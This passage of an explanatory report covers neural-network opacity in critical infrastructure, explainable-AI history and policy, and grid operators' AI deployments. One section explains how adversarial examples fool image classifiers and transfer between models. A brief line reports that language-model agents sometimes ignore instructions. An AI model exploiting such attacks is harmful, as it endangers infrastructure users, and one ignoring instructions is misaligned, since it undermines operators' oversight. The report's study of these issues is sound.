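# Trustworthy AI and the Black-Box Problem in Critical Infrastructure

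## What is the black-box problem, and why does it matter in critical infrastructure?

The black-box problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is the difficulty of explaining why a model produced a particular output, even when its inputs and outputs are known. A model whose outputs people cannot explain in this way is called a black-box model. The problem especially affects neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs through many weighted sums and simple non-linear steps, using weights learned from data. Neural networks can recognise images, forecast electricity demand and write text, often more accurately than older methods that people could follow line by line. Yet the engineers who build a network can inspect every number inside it and still be unable to explain why it raised a particular alarm.

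The consequences of an AI system giving no reason for its output can be far more serious in critical infrastructure than in film recommendation. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, security or the economy. The US government counts sixteen sectors as critical, among them energy, water, transport, dams, nuclear reactors, healthcare and financial services. The organisations that run these services already use neural networks for some tasks. They have to act on the outputs, sometimes within minutes, and answer for the results.

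### How a neural network computes

Suppose a grid operator wants a warning when a power line is heading for trouble. A toy network for the job takes two inputs: *a*, the line's loading as a fraction of its limit, and *b*, wind's share of the electricity supply. It computes two intermediate quantities, which engineers call hidden units, and combines them into a risk score *r*:

h₁ = max(0, a + b − 1)

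h₂ = max(0, a − b)

r = 2h₁ + h₂

The whole model is r = 2·max(0, a+b−1) + max(0, a−b), and the network raises an alarm when r is at least 1.

If a line is at 90% of its limit while wind supplies 60% of the power, then a = 0.9 and b = 0.6. This gives h₁ = 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The score is 2 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.3, and the alarm sounds.

Without the max(0, …) step, which turns negative numbers into zero, the formula would reduce to a single weighted sum, 3a + b − 2, and the same increase in wind would always raise the score by the same amount. With the step, whether wind makes the line riskier depends on the circumstances, even in a formula this simple. When loading is held at 0.9, the score is 0.9 with no wind, falls to 0.8 when wind reaches a tenth of supply, then climbs to 1.0 at three tenths and 1.3 at six tenths.

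A person can still fully understand the toy network. Each of its two hidden units is either at zero or above it, which makes four combinations, and within each combination one simple formula gives the score. An engineer could also explain that the alarm occurs because the line is nearly full while wind supplies much of the power, and that this coincidence accounts for 1.0 of the 1.3.

Both aids disappear as the network grows. A network with 100 hidden units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off combinations, more than a million trillion trillion, though a real network will reach only some of them. A network with 1,000 inputs (flows and voltages from across a region), two layers of 1,000 hidden units each and one output is still modest, but it has about two million weights. A person reading through its arithmetic for a single alarm, at one multiplication per second without sleep, would need more than three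 weeks.

Having enough time to follow every calculation would not solve the problem, because the numbers also come without labels for what they represent. A person chose the toy network's weights, so each hidden unit stands for something an engineer can recognise. In a real network, a computer sets the weights through training. It usually starts with random weights, compares the network's outputs with recorded outcomes, adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Ordinary training selects for accuracy, so a hidden unit need not match any human concept. After three weeks, our reader would have a complete and correct account of the arithmetic behind the alarm, such as a sum of 0.41 that the next step multiplied by −0.07. People want a reason so that they can compare it with what they know about the line and tell whether the same mistake would recur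 tomorrow, but this account would not let her do either.

A model can be opaque without being random. The toy model gives 1.3 every time it receives the same inputs, and a network with two million fixed weights would, in principle, also repeat its output. An operator can still have no idea why the network gives that output. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, often vary their answers because their developers add randomness when generating text.

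### Three sources of opacity

*How the Machine "Thinks"* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three easily confused reasons why people cannot see how a model works: secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the scale and character of the model itself.

Secrecy would make even the toy opaque if a vendor sold it in a sealed box and refused to disclose the formula. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, notes that equipment makers increasingly build AI into the devices they sell, including models that predict how a grid's frequency will move. Secrecy is therefore a current problem for infrastructure. Contracts and disclosure laws can cure it, but they don't help a shift supervisor who has the formula and has never learned to read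 one. She lacks technical knowledge, which training or a colleague with the right background can provide.

Even full disclosure to experts does not remove the opacity that comes from the model itself. Burrell's example was a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. A person might explain how to recognise an 8 by describing two stacked loops, but the network's hidden units do not divide up the task into shapes like loops and bars.

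The distinction matters in practice because an operator that buys a neural network may face all three obstacles at once. A vendor has an interest in attributing opacity to the mathematics when the real reason is commercial secrecy. A regulator can demand and receive the model's weights and still not understand how it works. From here on, "black-box problem" means the opacity of the model itself, the only one of the three obstacles that nobody yet knows how to remove through agreement or education.

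### Transparency, explainability, interpretability

People working on the black-box problem use the terms transparency, explainability and interpretability inconsistently, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes them clearly in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. Transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user.

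For the toy network, transparency would cover the records of who built it, from which data, and for which lines, as well as the fact that it scored 1.3 at a given minute. Explainability would cover how the network computed that score through h₁ and h₂. Interpretability would let the operator understand what a score of 1.3 means for this line and why it deserves attention.

CISA and its partners define these terms differently. They use "explainability" for why a system made a specific decision, and "transparency" for how the system works as a whole and how open its development is. Because one agency uses "explainability" for the "how" of a decision and another for the "why", an operator that writes "the system shall be explainable" into a purchase contract has not yet specified what it wants.

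Machine-learning researchers often use a more concrete distinction that cuts across both schemes and is more useful here. An interpretable model is simple enough in form for a person to follow how it reaches each output, as with the toy. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black-box model's output that a separate method produces afterwards, and it may not be faithful to the model.

### Where AI sits in an industrial control system

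Infrastructure runs on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) defines OT broadly to include industrial control systems, transport systems and building automation. These systems all detect or cause changes in the physical world, whereas ordinary information technology (IT), such as payroll or email, handles only data.

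Engineers commonly describe an OT installation with the Purdue model, which Theodore J. Williams and a consortium of industry and Purdue University developed in the 1990s. The model divides the installation into levels, from the machinery at the bottom to the business offices at the top. The table lists the AI uses that CISA describes at each level, with a waterworks added as an illustration.

| Level | What sits there | In a waterworks | Kind of AI |
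|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators that move things | Pressure gauges, valves, pump motors | Source of the readings from which predictive models learn |
| 1: local controllers | Small rugged computers that regulate one piece of the process | The controller that keeps a tank at its set level | Lightweight, pre-trained predictive models that flag anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
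| 2: local supervision | Systems that oversee one process, with screens for staff | The pumping station's control screens | Predictive models that spot early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that coordinate a site and store its history | The archive of pressure and flow readings | Models that predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to staff |
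| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Planning, purchasing, billing | Large language models and AI agents for office work; analysis of OT and IT data together, including threat detection |

Predictive models dominate levels 0 to 3, while language models are mostly used in the offices, where they may work on data exported from the plant. NIST reinforces this separation by advising operators who follow the Purdue model to set their firewalls to block devices on level 4 from communicating directly with levels 2, 1 or 0. With those firewalls in place, an office chatbot that misreads a maintenance report has no direct connection to a valve. A small neural network inside a level 1 controller can act on equipment directly, and it also has to respond fast enough for the process it regulates.

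### Advisory and closed-loop use

Whether a person decides what to do with the model's output before it affects equipment is a better guide to the stakes than the level. In advisory use, a person decides whether to follow the model's recommendation, while in closed-loop use the output acts on equipment without a person approving each action.

The toy network could serve either use with the same formula. If a score of 1.3 lights a lamp in the control room, and the staff on duty then decide whether to reroute power, the use is advisory. If the same score triggers an automatic order for wind farms to cut their output, the use is closed-loop.

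The network now affects its own inputs. Suppose the automatic cut lowers wind's share from 0.6 to 0.5 and the line's loading from 0.9 to 0.8. The score drops to 2 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9 and the alarm clears. If the system then restores the wind farms, both inputs return to their earlier values, the score rises to 1.3, and the cycle begins again. Control engineers have remedies for this familiar kind of oscillation, such as waiting for the score to fall far below 1 before restoring anything. But a test on recorded data would never reveal the fault, because recorded inputs do not respond to what the model does.

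Advisory and control uses also differ in speed. CISA and its partners urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. When AI only advises, a person has time to check its output, but needs some basis for doing so. Someone who sees only "1.3" has little basis for deciding whether to follow it or ignore it.

### What sets infrastructure apart

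Banks and hospitals also use models they cannot explain, but power grids and water networks have special requirements. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a NIST plan for guidance on AI in critical infrastructure, lists the sector's stringent requirements: deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. Graceful degradation means losing functions in stages, for instance from full automation to partial automation to manual control. Fail-safe operation means that a fault leaves the equipment in a harmless state. Such requirements stem from the nature of the systems themselves.

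The most obvious risk is physical harm. People can restart an office computer when it malfunctions, but NIST points out that a restart may be unacceptable in operational technology (OT), where even a momentary interruption can matter and human safety comes before everything else, including protecting the process. A wrong output can add too much of a chemical to drinking water or send a train onto an occupied track, and correcting the output later does not undo the harm.

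Power, water, telecommunications and transport also depend on one another, so an incident in one can cause failures in the others. García Rábade (2026), in *A de apagón*, recalls how Spain lost electricity and communications together at midday on 28 April 2025. The costs spread too, and the energy company Repsol has sued Spanish power firms for €120 million over the blackout, according to Euronews' *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m over 2025 blackout* (2026). The blackout is evidence about grids, not AI, but if a model acts on grid equipment, the damage from one bad output could spread beyond the operator's own facilities in the same way.

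Emergencies of that size are rare, so there is little data about them. Ten years of hourly grid records contain about 87,600 rows, and a ten-hour blackout contributes only ten. Simulation can fill part of the gap. A study in the journal *Joule* examined billions of possible triggering events on Europe's grid, as SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026) reports. It found that the grid could become more prone to blackouts as it approaches zero carbon emissions, unless Europe spends an extra €1.1 billion to €2.5 billion a year on stability and transmission. A neural network trained on past records would see few emergencies, and the future grid will not behave like the one in those records. People also have little experience with such emergencies. Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC, has warned that the country's process for restoring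 power after a blackout has never been fully tested, according to González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*.

Typical IT components last three to five years, but NIST puts the usual lifetime of OT at 10 to 15 years and notes that some systems exceed 20. Many OT systems run on software that their vendors no longer support and have little spare memory or computing power, and operators may have to schedule an outage weeks ahead to change anything. A neural network installed in such a system could easily still be in use after the team that trained it has left. An engineer who inherits conventional control logic can slowly read it and work out what her predecessors intended. If she inherits a neural network with two million weights, she can test it again, but she can't work out anyone's intentions from the weights because they don't contain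 any.

Finally, operators must justify their actions to an authority that can fault them. González reports that after the 2025 blackout the CNMC reprimanded Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, for coordination failures and called on it to exercise greater control over the power stations responsible for restoring supply. Such inquiries examine who knew what and why they acted as they did. An operator that had relied on a neural network could hand over a log of every input and output, with times. The regulator could learn from the log that the score was 1.3 when the alarm sounded, but not whether 1.3 was a sensible score for that line on that day.

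## How did the trustworthy AI agenda grow out of opaque neural networks?

Trustworthy AI is a research and policy agenda. Its supporters list properties that would justify relying on an AI system, such as safety, robustness, transparency and accountability, and try to test for them. Governments took up the phrase around 2019, but part of the worry behind it is much older. Engineers were already trying to explain the outputs of neural networks in the early 1990s, when the networks were tiny by today's standards.

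### Early attempts to get rules out of networks

In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, a paper for a 1994 machine-learning conference, Thrun wrote that critics often faulted neural networks for being hard to understand, despite their success in practice. He proposed turning a trained network into if-then rules. His method, validity interval analysis, checks whether a proposed rule holds for every input it covers by passing ranges of values through the network instead of single values.

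For example, the toy network for power lines raises an alarm when 2·max(0, a+b−1) + max(0, a−b) is at least 1, where *a* is loading and *b* is wind's share. One possible rule for describing it is "if loading is at least 0.8 and wind's share is at least 0.7, raise the alarm". When both conditions hold, a + b − 1 is at least 0.5, so the first term is at least 1. The second term cannot be negative, so the rule is always right where it applies. But the alarm also sounds at a loading of 0.9 and a wind share of 0.6, which the rule does not cover. More rules could cover this case and others, but each one makes the list harder to read.

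Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, reviewed the existing methods and warned that networks might never reach their full potential without some way to explain their outputs. The tutorial *Understanding the data*, which draws on their survey, lists several tests of an extracted rule set, including fidelity (whether the rules match the network) and comprehensibility (whether a person can follow them). The toy example shows that improving one can worsen the other.

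Safety engineers had a more pressing reason to want explanations. In 2001 the UK's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, published Paulo Lisboa's review of safety-related neural networks in industry. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, cite it as an extensive survey of uses in medicine, industrial process control and defence. They add that these networks had stayed in advisory roles because nobody had made a convincing case that they were safe enough to do more than advise.

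Kurd and Kelly wanted an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They set four criteria: a network should compute the intended function, behave predictably and repeatably, tolerate faulty inputs, and never produce a hazardous output. They thought good test results were not enough to show that a network met the first criterion. An engineer who cannot analyse a network has trouble listing the hazards it might create, and so cannot show that she has dealt with them. Rules inferred only from inputs and outputs would not be enough either, since the network would remain a black box. For the fourth criterion, though, they suggested that limits or monitors on the output might be enough.

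The black-box problem was already limiting the use of neural networks in industrial safety a decade before the deep-learning boom. Two later findings made it harder to ignore in other fields.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found such examples for every image-recognition network they tested.

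They started with an image *x* that the network classified correctly and picked a wrong label *l*. They then looked for the smallest change *r* that made the network label *x* + *r* as *l*, while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a numerical search that penalised both large changes and outputs far from *l*. With changes that people could hardly see, they made AlexNet, then a leading network, classify a series of randomly chosen pictures as ostriches.

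Their tests on handwritten digits used both tailored changes and random noise. A network with two layers of 200 hidden units misclassified 1.54% of test digits. Tailored changes averaging 0.065, on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every digit in its training set. Random noise more than four times as strong made it misclassify only 4.3%. An operator that tests a model by adding realistic sensor noise could therefore get an excellent result but learn almost nothing about how the model performs in the worst case.

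The altered digits sometimes fooled other networks too. Those made for the 200-unit network caused a smaller one to err 20.3% of the time, though the error rate across all pairs of models ranged from 2% to 87.1%. An attacker might therefore not need access to the target network.

Opacity does not fully explain these failures, because Szegedy and colleagues also found them in simple linear classifiers, which only add up weighted pixels. One of these classifiers failed completely at an average change of 0.062, about the same as the networks. The researchers did connect the networks' "uninterpretable solutions" with counter-intuitive behaviour. They also found that individual hidden units were no more meaningful than random combinations of units, which undermines attempts to label the units one by one.

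*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) offers a reason. In a weighted sum with many inputs, tiny changes add up if they all push the sum the same way. Suppose a score adds 1,000 sensor readings, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker moves every reading by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1. If the score started at zero, that would be enough to set off the toy network's alarm. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03.

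That formula is easy to fool even though anyone can read it. Its readability does let an engineer work out the worst case for a weighted sum on paper. For a large network, she usually has to search for inputs that fool it, and a search that finds none does not prove that none exist. Researchers have proposed many attacks and defences since 2013, and theoretical work continues with *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which covers the type of network most associated with images.

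### The pneumonia model

The other finding, which did not depend on an attacker, came from a US project in the mid-1990s. The project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, described the project in 2015.

Neural networks were the most accurate at predicting which pneumonia patients would die. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted factors. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But a less accurate method, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk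 of dying.

Asthmatic patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. The project needed to know what would happen to them without that care, which the records didn't show. A hospital that followed the prediction might have sent home some of the people who most needed to be admitted.

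The project's researchers could have repaired the networks, for instance by retraining them without the asthma data, but they rejected the networks because they did not know what else the models had learned. A network might, for example, have learned that pregnancy was protective because pregnant women also received more aggressive care. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

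The researchers found the asthma rule in simpler models and inferred that the more accurate neural networks must have learned it too. The inference is reasonable, but nobody found the rule inside a network. The case documents a decision not to deploy a neural network, though it is often retold as a story about a network caught making a deadly mistake.

Caruana and colleagues then showed that a readable model need not be a poor one. Their model adds up a separate contribution from each factor, plus contributions from a few pairs of factors:

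score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve a doctor can look at, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of factors. The researchers trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others. It reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a harder-to-read method that combines many decision trees. The asthma term again wrongly lowered the predicted risk, but a doctor could delete it or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

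The model displayed these patterns, but recognizing that they were dangerous took medical knowledge. Infrastructure records could easily mislead a model in a similar way. If a utility inspects its weakest transformers every month and repairs them early, they may fail less often than the sound ones, and a model trained on the failure records could rate them as safe. A manager who then cut the inspections would be removing what had kept the failure rate low.

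### DARPA's explainable AI programme

Deep networks were spreading into defence by 2017, and in May that year the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched a programme on explainable AI. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the goal as systems that users can understand and "appropriately" trust. The qualifier matters because an explanation that persuades people to accept a wrong output does harm. The programme covered explainable models, the interfaces that present explanations, and the psychology of effective explanation.

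*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a programme update by Gunning (2017), listed questions a user should be able to ask. Some concern a single output, such as why the system did one thing and not another. Others concern the system in general: when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct it. Control room operators would want answers to both kinds, and a good explanation of a single output does not answer the general questions.

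*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 briefing by Turek, who then led the programme, describes three strategies that DARPA's teams pursued. Some teams built models that were interpretable from the start. Some modified deep networks to learn more explainable features. Others experimented on a finished model from outside to infer a simpler approximation of it. This third strategy is close to what Kurd and Kelly had found inadequate for a safety argument.

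The programme's results were mixed. Its user studies involved about 12,700 participants, some 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example through online work platforms. People preferred AI systems that explained their decisions, but this preference is weak evidence that they made better decisions with those systems. Turek concluded that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough. They were more helpful when the AI was wrong and especially valuable in unusual cases, but the mental effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. A grid emergency is hard and unusual, which favours explanations, but it also leaves staff very little attention for reading them.

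In one study, radiologists looked at example images chosen to explain how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung. They became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. Being able to predict a model's output is useful to someone checking it, but it is a different skill from judging whether the output is correct.

Developers benefited more clearly. One technique used explanation methods to check whether an image classifier relied on the right evidence, and raised its accuracy on similar-looking birds from 82.3% to 85.0%. The programme had produced tools for debugging models and reassuring users, but no general way to show why a deep network produced an output to the person who must act on it.

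### From research goal to policy

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from industry, universities and civil society to advise it on AI, and in April 2019 they published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. They defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and based their requirements on four ethical principles. One of these, "explicability", deals directly with black-box algorithms. The experts accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced an output, and in such cases they called for other measures, such as traceability, auditability and honest communication about what the system can do. They wanted stricter requirements where an error would have more severe consequences.

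In December 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in the federal government. It set nine principles for civilian agencies and required them to publish inventories of their AI uses. One principle requires that experts and users, as appropriate, can sufficiently understand an application's operations and outputs, but the order leaves agencies much of the decision about how much understanding is sufficient.

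NIST tried to be more exact in 2021 with four principles of explainable AI. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, its intended users should be able to understand that explanation, and the explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The fourth principle, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output.

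The second and third principles are hard to satisfy together. A list of the two million multiplications behind a network's alarm would be an accurate explanation, but a shift supervisor couldn't use it. The supervisor would understand "The line is busy and the wind is strong", but that might not be why the alarm sounded. NIST responded that different users need different explanations. The fourth principle is perhaps the most valuable for infrastructure, though it has little to do with explanation. A model can be designed to give no output outside its tested range even if nobody knows why it produces the outputs it does within that range.

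By the time NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, explainability had become one of several characteristics of trustworthy AI. The framework treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics. It also warns that the characteristics can conflict, so an organisation may have to give up some of one to get more of another. NIST is now revising the framework, after the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In its *Concept Note* of April 2026, NIST announced a profile for critical infrastructure that builds on the same framework.

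### How much of the agenda does opacity explain?

One way to test the connection is to ask which requirements would remain if every neural network became readable. The table sorts the requirements in the three official lists by that test.

| Document | About opacity itself | Harder to check because of opacity | Largely separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 2019 | Transparency | Human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; accountability | Privacy and data governance; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being |
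| Executive Order 13960, 2020 | Understandable | Accurate, reliable and effective; safe, secure and resilient; responsible and traceable; regularly monitored; accountable | Lawful and respectful of the nation's values; purposeful and performance-driven; transparent (about agencies' use of AI) |
| NIST framework, 2023 | Explainable and interpretable | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent | Privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed |

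Only one entry in each list is mainly about opacity. The sorting is debatable, particularly for fairness, since a readable model makes some kinds of bias easier to spot. But an auditor can compare a model's error rates for two groups without examining its internal workings, and neural networks played little part in the history of the entries in the last column.

Privacy rules came out of a fear that databases would hold secret files on citizens, and a US government committee proposed a code of fair information practices in 1973. Accountability was a problem for ordinary software too. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. Helen Nissenbaum used the case in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) to show how responsibility disappears when many people and companies contribute to a system. The modern fairness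 debate owes much to the news organisation ProPublica, which reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a score used in US courts, wrongly marked black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white ones. COMPAS was opaque because its vendor kept the formula secret, not because it was a neural network.

It is therefore fair to say that explainable AI grew out of opaque neural networks as a research field, but the claim is too strong for trustworthy AI as a policy agenda, because policymakers combined the black-box problem with older concerns that had their own supporters and laws. Opacity still has more influence than its single entry in the table suggests, because it weakens the evidence for the entries in the middle column. It also matters more in infrastructure than in the agenda as a whole. A model that controls a pump may process no personal data and rank no people, so the remaining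 concerns are safety, reliability, security and accountability, which are all harder to establish when nobody can interpret the model.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers object to the agenda's name. Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) distinguishes trust from reliance. People rely on a bridge, and if it collapses they are harmed but not betrayed. On the accounts Ryan finds most convincing, trust requires someone who can act out of goodwill or be held responsible for a failure, and AI meets neither condition. AI can satisfy a less demanding account, which treats trust as a prediction based on past performance, but Ryan thinks this is only reliance. He also warns that calling AI trustworthy shifts attention away from the people who build and use it.

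Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the EU expert group, made a sharper attack when its guidelines appeared. In the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, he called trustworthy AI a marketing story invented by industry and argued that only people can be trustworthy. He also objected that the final text had turned the "red lines" he helped to draft into mere concerns. These were uses that Europe should never permit, including autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand and control. Even so, he considered the guidelines the best available anywhere.

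Most of those who replied to Ryan concede that machines have no goodwill. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, in *Keep trusting!* (2024), argue that trustworthiness in AI need not copy trustworthiness in people. They would call a system trustworthy if it is reliable and also has features people value, such as transparency, fairness and respect for human autonomy. Another answer, found in the EU guidelines, is to extend trustworthiness to all the people and processes around a system. As for Metzinger's charge of empty ethics, the EU AI Act later banned some forms of social scoring, but not models that people cannot understand.

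Zanotti and colleagues are right that a word can have a special meaning when applied to machines. But Ryan's distinction is safer for an operator, because "trustworthy" on a vendor's brochure can suggest that somebody has accepted responsibility when nobody has. An operator can instead ask separately what evidence justifies relying on this model for this task, and which person or company will be responsible if that evidence is wrong.

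## Where do neural networks shape infrastructure decisions, and what can go wrong?

Infrastructure operators mostly use AI to make forecasts, inspect equipment and find information. Electricity companies have documented their uses best. In most of those uses, a person still decides what to do with the output, but in a few the system acts by itself.

### Forecasting demand and balancing the grid

A grid operator must keep generation and consumption equal at every moment, so it has to forecast how much power people will use. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian hydropower utility, tried a simple neural network on a single substation in 2018. Thomas reports in *Redefining load forecasting and management* that the utility has used deep neural networks (networks with many layers) for its daily forecasts since October 2023. The older forecasting models still run alongside them, and staff can step in when the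 forecasts differ widely.

During a heatwave on 22 May 2024, the oldest of these models predicted a drop in demand that never came, and an operator had to correct its forecast by 1,500 MW, about the output of a very large nuclear reactor. The neural networks forecast demand correctly that day. This is only one day, taken from the company's own assessment, but operators most need a good forecast on unusual days. Sylvain Clermont, lead author of a UN case study on the project, expects Hydro-Québec to stop using the old model once it is confident in the new one. The company would then lose a quick way to notice when the networks go wrong.

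Belgium's grid operator, Elia, uses an AI tool to forecast the gap between supply and demand. The tool cut forecast error by 41%, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *AI and energy*.

Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's transmission grid, has automated both the forecasting and the buying of the energy it uses to balance supply and demand. When the two differ, Swissgrid pays power producers and others to adjust at short notice. It can use a slower reserve or a faster, automatic one, which it prefers to save for critical situations. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* describes a system that monitors the balance, picks the cheaper suitable reserve and activates it, with no one approving each purchase. Swissgrid's job notice *Intern Machine Learning & Automation (80-100%)* confirms that machine-learning models forecast how much balancing energy the grid will need. The models may or may not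 be neural networks.

At first the autopilot only gave advice, and control-room staff hardly used it, partly because it took too much of their time. Steiner writes in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that Swissgrid brought in interns to increase its use, then made it fully automatic between January and May 2025. Staff still check its results regularly. Neither of Swissgrid's accounts includes an error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how often the autopilot makes a bad choice.

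### Language models in grid operations

California ISO (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western US, receives more than 700 requests a day to take generators or power lines out of service. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time. CAISO's *California ISO 2025 Year in Review* describes a pilot that used large language models to help with the reviews. Khuhro, an executive at OATI, the company that supplies the system, writes in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the models were in daily use by 2026.

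The system consists of several agents, which are language models that can call other software and carry out a task in steps. Each night they check more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes and flag anomalies. Another agent answers questions about procedures and cites its sources. Human reviewers make the final decisions.

In Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, an OATI representative says the system is not really making predictions. That is fair when the system looks up a procedure, but deciding which requests to flag is a judgement that can be wrong. Suppose the grid can spare either of two lines but not both on the same day. If the agents miss the clash and a busy reviewer concentrates on the flagged requests, the grid loses both lines. Khuhro reports how fast the agents work but not how many clashes they miss. The Latitude Media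 article also relays a warning from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that language models invent data categories and sometimes ignore instructions.

RTE, the French grid operator, is at an earlier stage. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes agents that plan a grid study and pass the calculations to an ordinary physics simulator. In preliminary tests, an agent completed an "N-1" analysis, which checks whether the grid would survive the loss of any one component. The researchers have not yet measured how reliably it does this. Engineers can inspect the simulator's equations, and the system can export a script for them to rerun, but the agent's choices of what to simulate and what to leave out of its summary are opaque.

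The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, is also testing a language model for control rooms. An EPRI (2026) presentation shows an early version that covers a single substation.

| Operator and task | Kind of model | Use | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydro-Québec: demand forecasts | Deep neural networks | Advisory | Daily operation since 2023 | Thomas |
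| Swissgrid: buying balancing energy | Machine-learning forecasts with automatic activation | Closed-loop | Daily operation since 2025 | Steiner |
| CAISO: reviewing planned outages | Language-model agents | Advisory | Daily operation by 2026 | Khuhro |
| RTE: grid studies | Language-model agents with a physics simulator | Advisory | Preliminary tests | Picault and Goubet |
| EPRI: summaries for control rooms | Language model with a graph of grid data | Advisory | Demonstration | EPRI |
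| National Grid and Emerald AI: cutting a data centre's demand when the grid is strained | AI that reschedules computing jobs | Closed-loop, on non-critical jobs | Five-day trial, December 2025 | Thomas |

### Other sectors, and how much adoption there is

Public accounts from other sectors mostly describe advisory tools, and some examples are several years old. Pacific Gas and Electric announced in November 2024 that staff at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant would use generative AI to search plant documents, a task separate from reactor control. The Washington utility DC Water has used deep learning to spot sewer defects in video footage. Deutsche Bahn has an AI assistant that suggests how dispatchers on suburban lines should reorder trains after a delay. Europe's Maastricht air-traffic centre has used machine learning to predict the routes aircraft will actually fly. Telecommunications is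 more automated, since equipment makers sell mobile operators software that learns when traffic is low and switches off radio equipment to save power.

These examples do not show how common such systems are. The best available figure is from a 2026 study by the consultancy Kearney and others, which found that about 70% of AI initiatives in the energy industry never get beyond the pilot stage (reported in strom.ch's *When every quarter-hour counts*). That is a share of projects rather than decisions, and a single successful project may affect a whole country's grid. Operators are interested in AI, and 12 European transmission operators joined AI.grids, a shared research project with 48 partners, according to Balkan Green Energy News (2026).

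### Learning the wrong cue

A neural network can score well in tests by relying on an accidental correlation in its data. In an example from healthcare, Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospital systems (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, 2018). About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, against about 1% from the other, so a network could do well by recognising where an image came from. Networks could identify the hospital system more than 99.9% of the time. One model had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from those two systems, but 0.82 on images from a third.

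The same thing could happen to a power company that trains a network to find cracked insulators in photographs. If crews photographed most of the cracked insulators after storms and the intact ones on routine rounds, the network might learn to detect grey skies instead of cracks. Testing it on other photographs from the same archive would not expose the problem, because most of the cracked insulators in those would also appear under grey skies. The company might find out only when it changed its inspection schedule and the network began to miss cracks in good weather.

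By then the network might have passed thousands of insulators as sound. The company might have to inspect all of them again, because a neural network has no readable list of rules in which an engineer could find "grey sky" and then identify the results that depended on it.

### When the grid changes

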